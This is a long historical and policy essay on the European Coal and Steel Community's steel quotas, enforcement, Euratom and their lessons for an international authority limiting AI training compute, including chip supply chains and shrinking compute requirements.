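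The ban on industry interests would be worth keeping, but it would need to cover senior staff and any shares they hold in AI companies. Recruitment would suffer, because most people who understand frontier training work for the companies that do it, and three years away from the industry is a long time in AI. Higher pay would help, as would a shorter ban for junior staff.

Equal seats for producers, workers and customers would protect a compute authority from capture less well than they protected the Coal and Steel Community. Employees of AI companies often own shares in them, and the largest customers for chips are also AI developers. The treaty's formula would give no seats to people outside the industry who would bear the risks of a dangerous model.

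The *Meroni* rule would be more useful. Under it, developers could propose tests and measure their own FLOP, but they could not decide which training runs were safe enough to go ahead. The authority would have to make that decision, give its reasons and defend them in court. It would also have to check the developers' measurements, since the scrap fund's officials accepted false certificates that looked genuine.

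The treaty protected least well against delay. GEORG could keep operating because the High Authority had not yet said no. A compute authority that let training runs continue while it considered them would give developers the same advantage, and a run could finish in months. Developers would need permission before starting a run, and the authority would need a deadline for answering so that it could not block a company by doing nothing.

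## What happened when steel production was put under quotas?

The Community first imposed production quotas in October 1980, twenty-one years after the ministers refused them for coal. The quotas covered most of the steel industry and lasted until the middle of 1988. The European Commission, the High Authority's successor, set a new production ceiling for each company every quarter.

### From voluntary limits to a manifest crisis

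Steelmakers had expected the boom of 1973–74 to continue and were enlarging their plants when demand fell. The nine countries then in the Community made 160 million tonnes of crude steel (steel not yet rolled into products) in 1974 and 126 million in 1977 (Tarr 1988, *The Steel Crisis in the United States and the European Community*). Prices inside the Community fell by 40 per cent in the first year of the crisis. Governments helped their steelmakers finish new plants without making them close old ones, which made the surplus worse.

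French steelmakers, with British and Italian support, asked for a declaration of manifest crisis in 1975. Sáez-García and Díaz-Morlán (2021), in *Industrial policy and competition policy*, recount that German companies, which had modernised earlier, opposed it, and that the Commission decided the slump was temporary. From January 1977 the Commission asked companies to limit their deliveries voluntarily. It negotiated each company's share through Eurofer, an association that steelmakers had just founded. Étienne Davignon, who became the commissioner for industry that year, added compulsory minimum prices for concrete reinforcing bars in May. He also introduced recommended prices for other products and restraints on imports.

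About eighty small steelmakers near Brescia in northern Italy, known as the Bresciani, resisted. They made reinforcing bars cheaply from scrap and could afford to sell them below the minimum price. One Italian producer told the Court of Justice that only half the makers of these bars had joined the delivery programmes in 1977, compared with up to 90 per cent of companies elsewhere in the industry. The Commission threatened the Bresciani with large penalties and then made a deal. By Tarr's account, they agreed to respect the prices and in effect received a quota for sales to other Community countries.

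Demand and prices dropped again in the summer of 1980, and the voluntary system collapsed. The Bresciani and some German companies, above all Klöckner, would not accept their limits. The German government had opposed compulsory quotas, but with the big Ruhr steelmakers now in financial trouble, it accepted them in exchange for a policy of phasing out state aid to steel, according to Alter and Steinberg. On 31 October 1980, with the ministers' unanimous consent, the Commission declared a manifest crisis and imposed quotas through Decision 2794/80.

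### How to calculate a quota

The quota formula started from a company's past production. *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Reischl* (1981) explained it to the Court when the German steelmaker Krupp challenged its quotas. For each month of the quarter, the Commission chose the same calendar month from the three years between July 1977 and June 1980 in which the company had rolled the most steel. The company's output in the three chosen months was its reference production. The Commission then subtracted a percentage, which it set each quarter for each of four groups of rolled products. Crude steel had its own quota, with a cut that depended on the company's mix of products.

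Suppose a company's best October for one product group was in 1979, when it made 42,000 tonnes, its best November was in 1978, with 38,000 tonnes, and its best December was in 1979, with 40,000 tonnes. Its reference production for the last quarter of 1980 would be the total, 120,000 tonnes. With a cut of 20 per cent, a figure chosen only for illustration, its quota would be 96,000 tonnes. A second rule limited the share of the quota it could sell inside the common market. If 75 per cent of its deliveries in its best twelve months had gone to Community customers, it could sell them at most 72,000 tonnes.

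Companies could ask for a larger quota if new equipment had raised their total capacity by more than 15 per cent over 1979. Krupp asked for one after installing a new furnace. The Commission calculated that Krupp's capacity had risen by 9.35 per cent and refused, but for the next quarter it calculated 16.98 per cent and raised the quota. A hardship clause also covered companies with exceptional problems, and the Commission used it fairly generously for export orders.

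Krupp complained that its quota had come out of a computer without an explanation. Reischl replied that the published decision contained the whole formula, so Krupp could calculate its quota itself. The steel quotas were a clear improvement on the scrap fund's levies, which Meroni had been unable to check.

As a side effect, the formula gave a higher reference figure to companies that had ignored the voluntary limits, because its reference years included the period when those limits applied. Reischl pointed out that Ferriera Padana, the reinforcing-bar maker that had described the poor take-up of the voluntary programmes, had itself exceeded their limits in the months used to calculate its quota.

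The Commission was more careful to prevent a last-minute rush. Steelmakers were using only about half their capacity, so they could have doubled their output in October 1980 before the Commission imposed quotas. On 11 October, the Commission announced that it intended to count the whole month's output toward the quotas. The Court later accepted this because companies had been warned and could still cut production in November and December.

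### Inspections, fines and Klöckner

The system covered about 350 companies, which had to declare their production. To check the figures, the European Commission required them to keep records of each batch of steel cast, daily output, stocks, working hours, and electricity and fuel purchases. The Commission also sent auditors accompanied by engineers, some of whom worked for competing steelmakers. The Italian company Rumi at first refused to let them in because it feared for its trade secrets, but it later admitted them and, according to Reischl, reported no special problems.

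Electricity records helped to show how far San Carlo, a small Italian producer of reinforcing bars, had exceeded its quota. The quota for the last quarter of 1980 was 5,792 tonnes, and San Carlo seemed to have made 6,798. After inspectors established how much electricity it had used, it admitted to another 1,000 tonnes, which put it 35 per cent over. Reischl (1983), in *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Reischl*, recounts that the Commission fined San Carlo 165,570 ecus, or 82.5 ecus for each excess tonne, a rate reduced because the company was short of money. San Carlo wanted a fine based on its profit. Reischl answered that a company selling at a loss could then exceed its quota almost without risk.

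By February 1983 the Commission had fined eighteen companies for exceeding their quotas, eleven of them Italian, according to a parliamentary answer in Hansard (1983). The fines totalled about 45.6 million ecus, of which Klöckner owed 33.4 million, or 73 per cent.

Klöckner fought the quotas in a series of court cases. In the Court of Justice's *Klöckner-Werke v Commission* (1982), it argued that the Council had never properly consented to the system, that every company was entitled to use a minimum share of its capacity, and that the quotas ignored the illegal subsidies its rivals received. It also wanted its exports exempted, but the Court rejected this because steel sold abroad could return to the Community and disrupt the market. When Klöckner contested a fine in *Klöcknerwerke v Commission* (1983), it also alleged that the Commission had broken a promise not to impose it.

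Besides imposing fines, the Commission revised the quotas in 1981, reducing the extra tonnage that some continental producers had received. As part of that revision, producers negotiated over compensation for British Steel because strikes had lowered its reference output. Companies could also transfer quotas to each other if they told the Commission first. Ferriera Padana had complained that companies received quotas, and could sell them, even after they had stopped production.

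Enforcement became stricter over time. A December 1982 decision required companies to declare their deliveries by country, and another a year later required a production certificate for every delivery. Alter and Steinberg still consider compliance poor. They cite the economist Kent Jones, who found that cheating on prices stopped only when higher input costs brought the price companies wanted to charge into line with the official price. The fines don't show how common cheating was, because only companies that inspectors caught were fined. But they show that the Commission was willing to punish large companies as well as small ones. In March 1990, almost two years after the quotas ended, it fined the Italian state steelmaker Finsider for exceeding them.

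### What the producers wanted

Most large steelmakers wanted production limits, as long as their competitors had to obey them too. When the first quotas were due to expire in June 1981, the steelmakers tried to replace them with voluntary agreements. The British minister Norman Tebbit said they had succeeded for heavy plates and heavy sections (Hansard, 1981). But one German company had refused to cut its output of hot-rolled coil, and the makers of reinforcing bars could not agree, so the ministers kept compulsory quotas for those products. Coil and the products made from it accounted for about half of the Community's steel.

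Tebbit acknowledged that the restraints "might be crudely called a cartel". Prices had fallen below the costs of even the most efficient companies, and producers were raising their prices by 10 to 15 per cent in the second half of the year.

Makers of cold-rolled stainless steel, which the quotas never covered, set up their own cartel through private agreements in 1983 and 1986. The 1986 agreement set each company's share of deliveries to seventeen national markets and imposed fines of up to 250 ecus a tonne, backed by deposits. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 18 July 1990* (1990) found that this agreement broke the treaty's cartel ban. Davignon and the commissioner for competition had warned Eurofer in January 1983 not to use the official measures as an excuse for private cartels. But Commission officials had met the stainless producers between 1980 and 1982 to look for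 ways to improve the market, and Davignon's office received a copy of the 1983 agreement soon after the companies signed it. Steelmakers must have found it hard to see why the quotas required them to share the market for some products while the treaty forbade them to share it for stainless steel.

### State aid in exchange for closures

Quotas limited steel output but did not close any plants. In early 1981 the Commission admitted that its measures so far had slowed the growth of capacity but had not reduced capacity. Meanwhile governments were covering their steelmakers' losses, although the treaty prohibited such aid. Germany, whose companies received much less, threatened to put duties on subsidised steel from other member countries.

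The ministers agreed unanimously on new rules on state aid, which took effect in August 1981. A government could normally aid a steelmaker only as part of a restructuring plan that reduced capacity, and payments had to stop by the end of 1985. The Commission also made its approval depend on companies respecting the quotas and price agreements. In 1965 the High Authority had used the same treaty article to legalise coal subsidies it could not stop, but this time the Commission obtained closures in return.

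Governments bargained hard over how much capacity to close. By September 1982 they had offered to close only 14 million tonnes of capacity in hot-rolling mills, which shape hot steel into products such as strip and beams. That December their industry ministers met at Elsinore in Denmark and agreed to close 30 to 35 million tonnes. Sáez-García and Díaz-Morlán report that the industry had closed 31.1 million tonnes by the end of 1986, or 18 per cent of its 1980 capacity. It had also cut 273,000 jobs since the end of 1979, about 40 per cent of the total.

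Governments spent 37.8 billion ecus on the industry between 1980 and 1985. More than 60 per cent of this went to keeping companies running, and only 2.3 billion ecus to the costs of closing plants. Four state-owned groups, which had made 40 per cent of the Community's steel in 1979, received 78 per cent of the aid. Italy paid its steelmakers 1,872 ecus for every tonne of capacity they closed, while the Netherlands paid 263. The German government and the Dutch steelmaker Hoogovens challenged some of the Commission's approvals in court and lost.

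Even after the closures, the Community had 21.7 million tonnes more hot-rolling capacity than it needed. In 1987 the Commission offered to extend the quotas until 1990 if Eurofer's members would close another 20 million tonnes. The members did not agree, so the quotas ended in mid-1988. By then a stronger economy had helped most of the large groups return to profit, but Finsider needed two more rescues.

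### Orderly contraction or official cartel?

Tarr, an American economist, thinks the quotas on their own did harm because they moved production from efficient companies to inefficient ones and kept the inefficient ones in business. He also argues that Europe cut its capacity considerably less than the United States, which protected its steelmakers from imports but let plants close if they lost money.

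Tarr's own figures only weakly support that comparison. Between 1977 and 1984, total capacity fell by 14 per cent in the Community and 15 per cent in the United States. From 1980, when the compulsory quotas began, it fell by 15 per cent in the Community and 12 per cent in the United States. Tarr replies that almost a quarter of the old integrated American capacity closed, but that efficient new mills offset this in the total. He also argues that the comparison should start in 1974. The first point is fair, but the second is hard to check because his table has no American capacity figure for 1974.

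The Community closed steel capacity at a similar rate to the United States but laid workers off more slowly, at great public expense. From 1980 to 1984, the number of steelworkers fell by 25 per cent in the Community and by 41 per cent in the United States. Supporters of the policy could see the slower layoffs as orderly contraction, and critics as delay.

Sáez-García and Díaz-Morlán defend the policy because they think that without it each government would have gone on subsidising its own steelmakers, as in the late 1970s. They also think ministers closed plants partly because they could blame the Commission. Warlouzet (2017) similarly argues from government archives, in *When Germany Accepted a European Industrial Policy*, that member states, particularly Germany, accepted European control to restrain their neighbours and avoid a costly subsidy race.

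This defence is persuasive for the aid rules but less so for the quotas. The conditions on aid forced governments to offer closures, while the quotas mainly supported prices, and it is uncertain how well they did that. Tarr cites an estimate that Davignon's measures raised Community prices, but prices fell sharply again in the early 1980s. The quotas did give the Commission something to offer, because companies that wanted aid had to obey them.

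### Would quotas work for AI training?

The steel quotas are good evidence that a common body can set limits for individual companies, check compliance and revise the limits. The Commission did so for some 350 companies for almost eight years, even as its most determined opponent repeatedly sued it. Some of its methods would suit a ceiling on AI training. Inspectors could compare a data centre's electricity use with the computation its owner declared. A compute authority could also copy the rule about October 1980 and count training from the day it announced a limit, so that developers would not gain by rushing to train before the limit took effect.

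The steel quota formula would work badly for AI compute. It based quotas on past output, which suited a shrinking industry, but the training compute of leading models has grown about fivefold a year. A developer limited to 20 per cent less compute than it used last year would have only 16 per cent of what it would otherwise have used this year. The formula would also reward the companies that had increased their compute fastest, as it rewarded steelmakers that had ignored the voluntary limits.

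Steelmakers also had a reason to cooperate that AI companies may lack. Their plants were half idle, and lower output meant higher prices for all of them. The system had the most trouble with companies that expected to gain more by selling freely, such as Klöckner and the Bresciani. A leading AI developer with a new data centre and plenty of customers would be in a similar position. Some developers might welcome a ceiling that spared them an expensive race, especially if it kept them ahead of smaller rivals. But they would have to trust the others to obey it, and the steel companies' voluntary limits failed twice in four years because some producers would not keep to them.

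Cheating on a compute ceiling would also do a different kind of harm. The steel quotas could work despite a fair amount of cheating, because the Commission cared about the total supply. If one of twenty equal-sized companies exceeded its quota by 35 per cent, as San Carlo did, total output would be less than 2 per cent too high. The Commission could also fine offenders later, as it did San Carlo more than a year and a half after the quarter ended. But if a single forbidden training run produced a dangerous model, compliance by the other nineteen companies would not make up for it, and a fine would come too late. A ceiling meant to prevent that would need inspectors who could stop a run before it finished, whereas the steel inspectors never had to stop production partway through.

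## Did the Community work, and what became of it?

The steel quotas ended in 1988, and the treaty behind them expired in 2002 with little effort to save it. By then western Europe had open markets in coal and steel, modern steelworks, plenty of fuel and no prospect of a war between France and Germany. The founders had wanted all of this, but it is harder to show that the Community caused it, because the treaty took effect early in a boom that lasted until the 1970s, and countries outside the Community grew richer too.

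### Trade and prices

The common market removed fewer barriers than its name suggests. It opened in February 1953 with coal, iron ore and scrap, and the only import duty that any of the six members charged on these was Italy's duty on coke, according to *Establisment of the common market for steel*, from the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly (PACE). Steel had both import duties and quotas, which the members had to abolish by 1 May 1953, although Italy kept some protection for longer. Alter and Steinberg write that no tariffs or quotas protected national markets when the common market opened, and that the opening was therefore mainly symbolic, but this is nearly true only of the first products, not of steel.

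Trade in coal and steel among the six then grew substantially, according to CVCE's *The economic and social role*. But most trade in western Europe was growing too. The economist William Diebold, who studied the years up to 1958, found little evidence that the Community had changed where companies made coal and steel or which countries bought from which.

Econometric work provides only limited evidence of whether the Community worked. Berger and Nitsch (2006) used data on 22 industrial countries from 1948 to 2003 and found that trade among the countries that later adopted the euro intensified gradually, which they attribute to a long series of policy changes. The coal and steel pool was one early step in that series, and a general customs union followed within five years, so the gradual rise in trade cannot show how much the pool contributed.

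The treaty also promised the lowest possible prices and equal treatment of buyers. The High Authority ended the crudest discrimination, such as official rules that set different prices for domestic and foreign steel. CVCE also credits it with introducing direct international freight rates. But other railway rates still favoured local producers, and the French government continued to control domestic steel prices in breach of the treaty. In some parts of France steel cost more than across the border, while in others it was probably cheaper than it would have been in an integrated market.

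### Modern mines and steelworks

Steel production in the six countries rose from 59.8 million tons in 1957 to 107.3 million in 1969, according to Poelmans's *Changes in the Structure of Coal and Steel Industries under the ECSC*. No steel company in these countries made more than 3 million tons a year in 1955, but by 1970 companies above that size made 55 per cent of the steel. Many of the new plants were on the coast, where they could use cheap ore and coal from overseas.

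The six members only roughly kept pace with the growth of world steel production, making 19.6 per cent of the world's steel in 1952 and 19.1 per cent in 1967. They kept up largely because of Italy, whose share of the Community's output doubled, mainly because a state-owned group built large coastal works. By Poelmans's figures, the other five members' share of world output fell from about 18 per cent to under 16.

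Britain, which had stayed out, did worse, with its share of world output falling from 7.8 per cent to 5.1. But Luxembourg, a founding member, also lost about a third of its world share, so Britain's decline is weak evidence that membership helped.

Gaps between efficient and inefficient producers also persisted, though competition should have narrowed them. In 1966, after thirteen years of the common market, French companies needed 16.4 hours of work to make a ton of steel, compared with 12.7 in West Germany and 10 in Italy. Alter and Steinberg blame French companies for keeping outdated plants open, and the government for supporting them with subsidies and loans.

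Coal mining also became more concentrated. Among the mines Poelmans could compare, those producing at least a million tons a year raised their share of output from 43 per cent in 1952 to 73 per cent in 1967. National policy probably contributed more to this than the High Authority did. West Germany paid inefficient mines to close and encouraged the rest to consolidate. Over about ten years, its mines gained roughly 10 per cent in labour productivity relative to Belgian mines on the same cross-border coalfield. Both countries belonged to the Community, so membership cannot explain the difference.

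The Community also did little to change how fast mining jobs disappeared. According to Hansard's *European Coal and Steel*, the number of workers on colliery books fell between the end of 1957 and the end of 1963 by 30 per cent in West Germany, France, Belgium and the Netherlands taken together, and by 27 per cent in Britain, which was not a member. The Community can more clearly be credited with helping miners who lost their jobs, since the High Authority paid part of the cost from its own levy.

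### Fair supply and the decline of coal

France and its neighbours had feared that Germany would keep Ruhr coal for its own steelmakers. This did not happen, and CVCE credits the Community with regular supplies of coal, ore and scrap. Alter and Steinberg think cheaper transport and abundant American coking coal removed the danger instead. The Community more plausibly deserves credit for 1953, when coking coal was still scarce and the High Authority could threaten to allocate it. By the end of the decade, a French steelmaker that could not get Ruhr coal could buy American coal.

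Coal's share of energy supply was also falling. EPRINC's *The European Oil Market* (1956) gives figures for the sixteen countries of the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, which included all six members. Coal and lignite (soft brown coal) supplied 80.6 per cent of their energy in 1950 and an estimated 74.3 per cent in 1955, while oil rose from 12.4 to 17.2 per cent. In the six alone, coal's share nearly halved in the decade to 1965, to 36.3 per cent. By 1977 coal and lignite met only 21.7 per cent of the Community's energy needs, even though it now included Britain, a large coal producer. These figures cover different groups of countries, but a share of 25 to 30 per cent for the six in 1970 would fit the trend.

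The High Authority had expected nearly the opposite. In 1957, during the energy shortage that followed the Suez crisis, it published a forecast that the Community would need 332 million tons of coal in 1965 and 362 million in 1975, up from 278 million in 1955 (Berger, 2009, *La CECA et la question de l’énergie*). It wanted mines to add 60 million tons of annual capacity over those twenty years. It underestimated how much customers would value cleaner fuels that were easier to handle, and it knew too little about the oil and gas fields that companies were then discovering. Even steelmakers came to need less coal for each ton of steel, much as AI developers now need less computation to reach a given capability.

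The treaty gave the High Authority power over coal, including the power to inspect every mine in the six countries, but not over the fuels that were replacing coal. Oil and gas came under the general economic treaty of 1957, and nuclear energy under a separate treaty. Berger calls the attempt at a common energy policy the story of a failure.

According to Taylor (2000), the European Union used roughly 235 million tonnes of coal in 2000, and its own mines supplied 32 per cent of it. The fifteen member countries together mined about 75 million tonnes, less than a third of what the six founding members had mined in 1958.

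### Did it prevent a war?

Schuman promised to make war between France and Germany "materially impossible". The Community did not literally do that. In 1957 West Germany made about 28 million tons of steel, two and a half times what the occupying powers had allowed it in 1950 and twice as much as France. The treaty did not stop a government from buying steel for tanks, and West Germany had started to rearm. The High Authority's statistics and inspectors would have made a build-up harder to hide, but a determined government could have expelled the inspectors.

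A more modest claim is that the Community removed one thing the two countries might have fought over. The historian John Gillingham supports this. *Revisiting John Gillingham, Coal, Steel, and the Rebirth of Europe, 1945-1955* (Hoerber, 2017) summarises his view that the plan replaced a French policy of holding Germany down with a real partnership, and so eliminated the main reason for conflict in Europe.

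The Saar gives some support to this view. France had separated this coal and steel region from the rest of Germany after the war. In 1955 Saar voters rejected a plan to place it under European supervision, and in 1957 the region joined West Germany. France accepted this peacefully, perhaps partly because the common market let French steelmakers keep buying Saar coal. But France also demanded compensation, including the right to keep mining some of that coal, so it did not rely on the common market alone.

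France and West Germany had other powerful reasons to keep the peace. Germany was divided, and both countries feared the Soviet Union. West Germany joined NATO in 1955 and placed its new army under the alliance's command. More than 200,000 American soldiers were based there for most of the Cold War, and France had nuclear weapons from 1960. Gillingham himself concludes that European integration could succeed only in the shadow of the Cold War, when the danger of nuclear destruction made older feuds seem small. If he is right, the Community depended on a peace that others had already secured.

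However, an alliance alone does not end rivalry between its members. Greece and Turkey both joined NATO in 1952 and came close to war over Cyprus in 1974. By then, France and West Germany had spent two decades settling disputes in common institutions. Their old rivalry did not return after the Cold War, even though Germany reunited and most American troops went home. But by that time the two countries shared far more than coal and steel rules, so the absence of renewed rivalry is better evidence for European integration as a whole than for the Coal and Steel Community, its first institution.

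France and West Germany would probably have stayed at peace without the Community, at least while American troops remained. The Community can reasonably be credited with settling the dispute over the Ruhr on terms both countries accepted and with making Germany's recovery less frightening to its neighbours. No one can measure how much that added to the chance of lasting peace.

### Did integration spread?

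Monnet hoped that the pool would lead to wider union, and the political scientist Ernst Haas turned this hope into a theory of "spillover". As Hart explains in *Haas, Ernst B*, the theory holds that once countries integrate one vital industry, they will integrate others if doing so increases the benefits and if they would lose more by going back than they would gain by recovering their sovereignty. For example, a common steel market works badly if each country's railways overcharge for carrying foreign steel, so the theory predicts that steel buyers will press for common transport rules. Haas also expected companies and unions that gained from the High Authority's decisions to shift some of their loyalty to it.

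The European Defence Community, an early disappointment, would have created a common army for the same six countries, but the French National Assembly rejected it in August 1954, and a proposed political community failed with it. The six had signed the defence treaty because the Americans wanted German troops after war broke out in Korea, not because of their integration in coal and steel. They signed it in May 1952, two months before the coal and steel treaty took effect. Haas's defenders can fairly reply that a coal market does not need a common army, but they have more trouble explaining why governments also refused a transport community, since unfair freight rates obstructed trade in coal and steel.

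The two treaties the six signed in Rome in 1957 are much better evidence for spillover. One created Euratom, for nuclear energy, and the other created the European Economic Community, a general common market. The six used the Treaty of Paris as their standard text. They also kept its procedure for national judges to refer questions to the European Court, which later became very important in EU law. Their officials already had five years of practice in this kind of cooperation.

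But the economic treaty let ministers make more of the decisions. The High Authority had mostly decided for itself, while in the new Community a Council of ministers decided on proposals from an executive called the Commission. The Commission could take a government to court for breaking the rules, but until the judges gained the power to fine governments in 1993, they could only declare that it had failed to meet its obligations. Alter and Steinberg conclude that the six had seen the High Authority at work and wanted less supranational power in the new Community.

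In 1967 the six merged the High Authority and the executives of the two newer Communities into a single Commission. Before the merger, the High Authority published a paper that people called the Community's "last will and testament". Governments responded that the Community was important but refused to work with the High Authority on the steel industry's problems. The treaties stayed separate after the merger, so the new Commission inherited strong powers over coal and steel but had weaker ones over almost everything else.

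The Commission used those strong powers in the 1980s, and for a while Haas's predictions seemed to come true. Producers and unions bargained with it at the European level, and many observers expected more common industrial policy. But when steel went into recession again in the early 1990s, governments refused to let the Commission intervene. More of them now believed in free markets, and they were tired of paying to support the steel industry. In March 1991 the Commission announced that the treaty would expire on schedule.

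Alter and Steinberg suggest that the treaty's expiry date made governments more willing to give the Commission exceptional powers in 1980, because they would not be surrendering them permanently. This is plausible, but the treaty still had almost twenty-two years to run, and the quotas' own short time limits gave governments better protection.

When the treaty expired on 23 July 2002, general EU law took over competition and trade in coal and steel, and the Community's remaining money went to research. The open market outlived the Community and spread to the rest of the economy, but the High Authority's powers to tax producers, set production quotas and divide scarce supplies did not. An authority over AI compute would need powers more like these, which governments let expire.

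### Three verdicts

Haas wrote in 1958 that "political integration is taking place", after seeing parties, unions and trade associations organise across borders. A year later three governments rejected the High Authority's coal plan. In 1975 he published *The Obsolescence of Regional Integration Theory*. Hart thinks Haas's theory did explain why integration advanced unevenly in western Europe, and was wrong mainly in predicting the same process in poorer regions.

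Gillingham calls the Community the "success of a failure". He blames its poor results partly on Monnet, who would not compromise, and partly on obstruction by heavy industry. Its successes were the Franco-German partnership and the precedent it set for later integration.

Milward was more interested in the bargain among governments than in what the High Authority achieved. He saw the pool as a substitute for the peace treaty that France and Germany never signed. In *The European Rescue of the Nation-State* (1992), he argued that integration had strengthened national governments. One of his examples was Belgium, which could manage the decline of its coal mines more easily with the Community's money and permission.

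The economic evidence supports Gillingham and Milward more than Haas's early work. It is hard to find a large change in steel output, productivity or mining employment that the Community clearly caused. Haas was right that a wider union would follow, but he overestimated how much of the demand for it would come from the coal and steel industries. The steelmakers' association, EUROFER, takes a more favourable view of the Community, and its *European steel industry and Commission mark 75th anniversary* (2026) describes the common market for steel as a decisive step.

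### Euratom and the limits of ownership

The Euratom treaty went further than the coal and steel treaty, at least on paper. Its Article 86 made Euratom the owner of "special fissile materials", mainly plutonium and enriched uranium.

Article 87 then gave most of the benefits of ownership back to the users. Anyone who had properly acquired the material had an unlimited right to use and consume it, subject to inspection, health rules and the supply agency's option to buy. An electricity company therefore paid for its fuel and used it much as an owner would. The Community also owned only materials that were subject to Euratom's inspections. Those inspections did not cover material that a government was processing for weapons, so France could make its bombs outside the system.

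The treaty's rules on supply were potentially stronger. Article 52 gave a Supply Agency the first option to buy ores and nuclear fuel produced in the member countries, and the exclusive right to sign supply contracts for both domestic and imported materials. But uranium was plentiful in the 1960s, so the agency had little to ration. In practice, buyers and sellers often negotiated their own terms and sent the contract to the agency to conclude.

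France went further and bypassed the agency. Under the treaty, the Council could confirm the supply rules after seven years, and if it did not, the Community should adopt new ones. The seven years ran out at the end of 1964, and the Council had done neither. The French government argued that the old rules had lapsed, and French organisations made supply deals without the agency. The Commission eventually sued France (*Commission v France*, case 7/71).

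In December 1971 the Court ruled against France. It held that the old rules remained in force until the Council replaced them. The member states had transferred powers to a permanent Community and could not take them back unless the treaty expressly allowed it. The ruling preserved the agency's exclusive right in law, but it came almost seven years after the disputed deadline, and the Court could not fine France.

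Common ownership of AI chips could also provide little control. If an international body held legal title to every advanced chip but companies kept an unlimited right to run them, it would have less control over computing than the High Authority had over steel, which it did not own. An exclusive right to approve chip sales would give the body more control, as long as chips were scarce and the largest governments could not buy them some other way.

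## Can compute be controlled as coal and steel were?

The usual case for controlling AI through its chips comes from Sastry and colleagues, who in 2024 compared compute with the other things a developer needs, mainly data, algorithms and skilled people. Anyone who gets hold of a dataset or an algorithm can copy it almost for free, and governments have struggled to prevent this. In the 1970s, for example, the United States tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. But a chip can't do one user's calculations while it is busy with another's, and whoever holds the chip can stop others from using it.

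"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" argues that four properties make compute easier to regulate. It is detectable, because large clusters of chips need big buildings and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because owners can refuse to sell or rent chips. It is quantifiable, because officials can count the chips and look up their speed. Its supply chain is also very concentrated, and at several steps only a few companies can do the work.

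### How the resources compare

| | Coal and steel | Compute | Which is easier to control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility of production | Mines and steelworks were impossible to hide | Chip factories and the largest data centres are conspicuous, but small clusters are not | Coal and steel |
| Number of producers | About a thousand companies in six countries | One to three companies at several steps of chip-making | Compute |
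| Excluding buyers | Possible in a shortage, but buyers could turn to imports or oil | Possible for chips, but not for copies of a published model | Compute, until someone publishes the model |
| Measuring quantity | Tons, checked against fuel and electricity records | Number of chips, operations per second and total FLOP | About equal |
| Ageing of stock | Both keep for years | New chips soon outclass old ones, but the old ones still work | Compute, slightly |
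| Link between quantity and danger | A tank needs roughly as much steel from one year to the next | The compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold a year | Coal and steel, by far |

In most of these respects, compute looks about as easy to control as coal, or easier. But the amount of compute someone needs to do harm keeps shrinking, and people can copy a finished model, which they can't do with steel.

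The largest data centres have become much easier to find since 2024, when Sastry and colleagues described AI supercomputers with tens of thousands of chips that used up to dozens of megawatts. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. The biggest sites are approaching a gigawatt, enough power for about a million American homes, and take around two years to build.

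An authority could find a data centre without knowing what its chips were doing. At full speed, Colossus 2 could do as much computation in about four days as Grok 4's training run required. At 40 per cent of full speed, which is more realistic for a large run, it would need about ten days, so an inspector who visited once a month could miss such a run completely.

Chips age rapidly, which helps a regulator that starts late. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. At that steady rate, chips sold in the past year make up 60 per cent of the computing power ever sold, and chips sold in the past three years make up 94 per cent. An authority that registered every new chip from its first day would soon cover most of the world's stock, even if it never found the chips sold earlier.

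However, the old chips would still pose a risk. As training methods improve, the same hidden cluster can produce a more capable model each year, even as its share of the world's compute shrinks.

### Chip-making and smuggling

Sastry and colleagues described a chip supply chain dominated by a few companies. Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. In 2020 TSMC did about 90 per cent of the contract manufacturing of advanced chips, and Samsung did the rest. Only ASML made the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

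AI chip manufacturing is still extremely concentrated. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) finds that a small number of factories produce nearly all high-end AI chips, and that a handful of suppliers provide the lithography machines and fast memory. Design is somewhat less concentrated, since Google and other large buyers now design chips for their own data centres, but they mostly depend on the same factories as Nvidia.

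China is the main exception. Export controls prevent it from buying ASML's most advanced machines, but the Chinese manufacturer SMIC has used older ones to make AI chips for Huawei. Sastry and colleagues had noted the view that such substitutes could work, though much less efficiently. That inefficiency is a serious handicap for a company that has to sell its chips at a profit, but less so for a government that wants a supply no foreign authority can cut off.

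The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Ansari cites an assessment that the controls have been "mostly successful", although buyers have evaded them by re-exporting chips through third countries. Barnett worries that smuggled chips leave no formal records for investigators to follow. Legal sales are also quickly increasing the number of AI chips in smaller countries, which makes tracking harder.

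Nobody could have smuggled enough coal to run a steelworks unnoticed, but an advanced AI chip fits in a suitcase and costs tens of thousands of dollars, and a smuggler might not need many. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 per cent of full speed, about 80 of them, or ten of the usual eight-chip servers, could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty within a year. Export controls can therefore slow a national industry that wants millions of chips but do little to stop a group that wants a hundred.

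### What does a fixed limit permit after three years?

Nobody knows exactly how fast better algorithms and training data are reducing the compute needed for a given capability. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2024 study that estimated an improvement of roughly two- to sixfold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold a year, based on the falling price of running open models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. That estimate applies to running models rather than training them.

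Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year for algorithmic progress in training, with an 80 per cent chance that the figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The highest of these estimates, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, comes from tracking the smallest training run that reached each level of capability. Epoch AI says the range is so wide because companies often keep their training compute secret, and because models soon score so well on a given test that it stops being useful for comparing them over several years.

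Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, developers would need only one twenty-seventh as much. A fixed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would then allow a model as capable as one that took 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the limit was set. To hold models to the original capability, the authority would have to lower the limit to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years a limit of *L* permits capabilities that originally needed *L* × *rᵗ*.

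| Yearly fall in compute needed | What 10²⁴ FLOP achieves after three years | Limit that would hold capability constant |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | What first took 8 × 10²⁴ | 1.25 × 10²³ |
| Threefold | What first took 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² |
| Tenfold | What first took 10²⁷ | 10²¹ |

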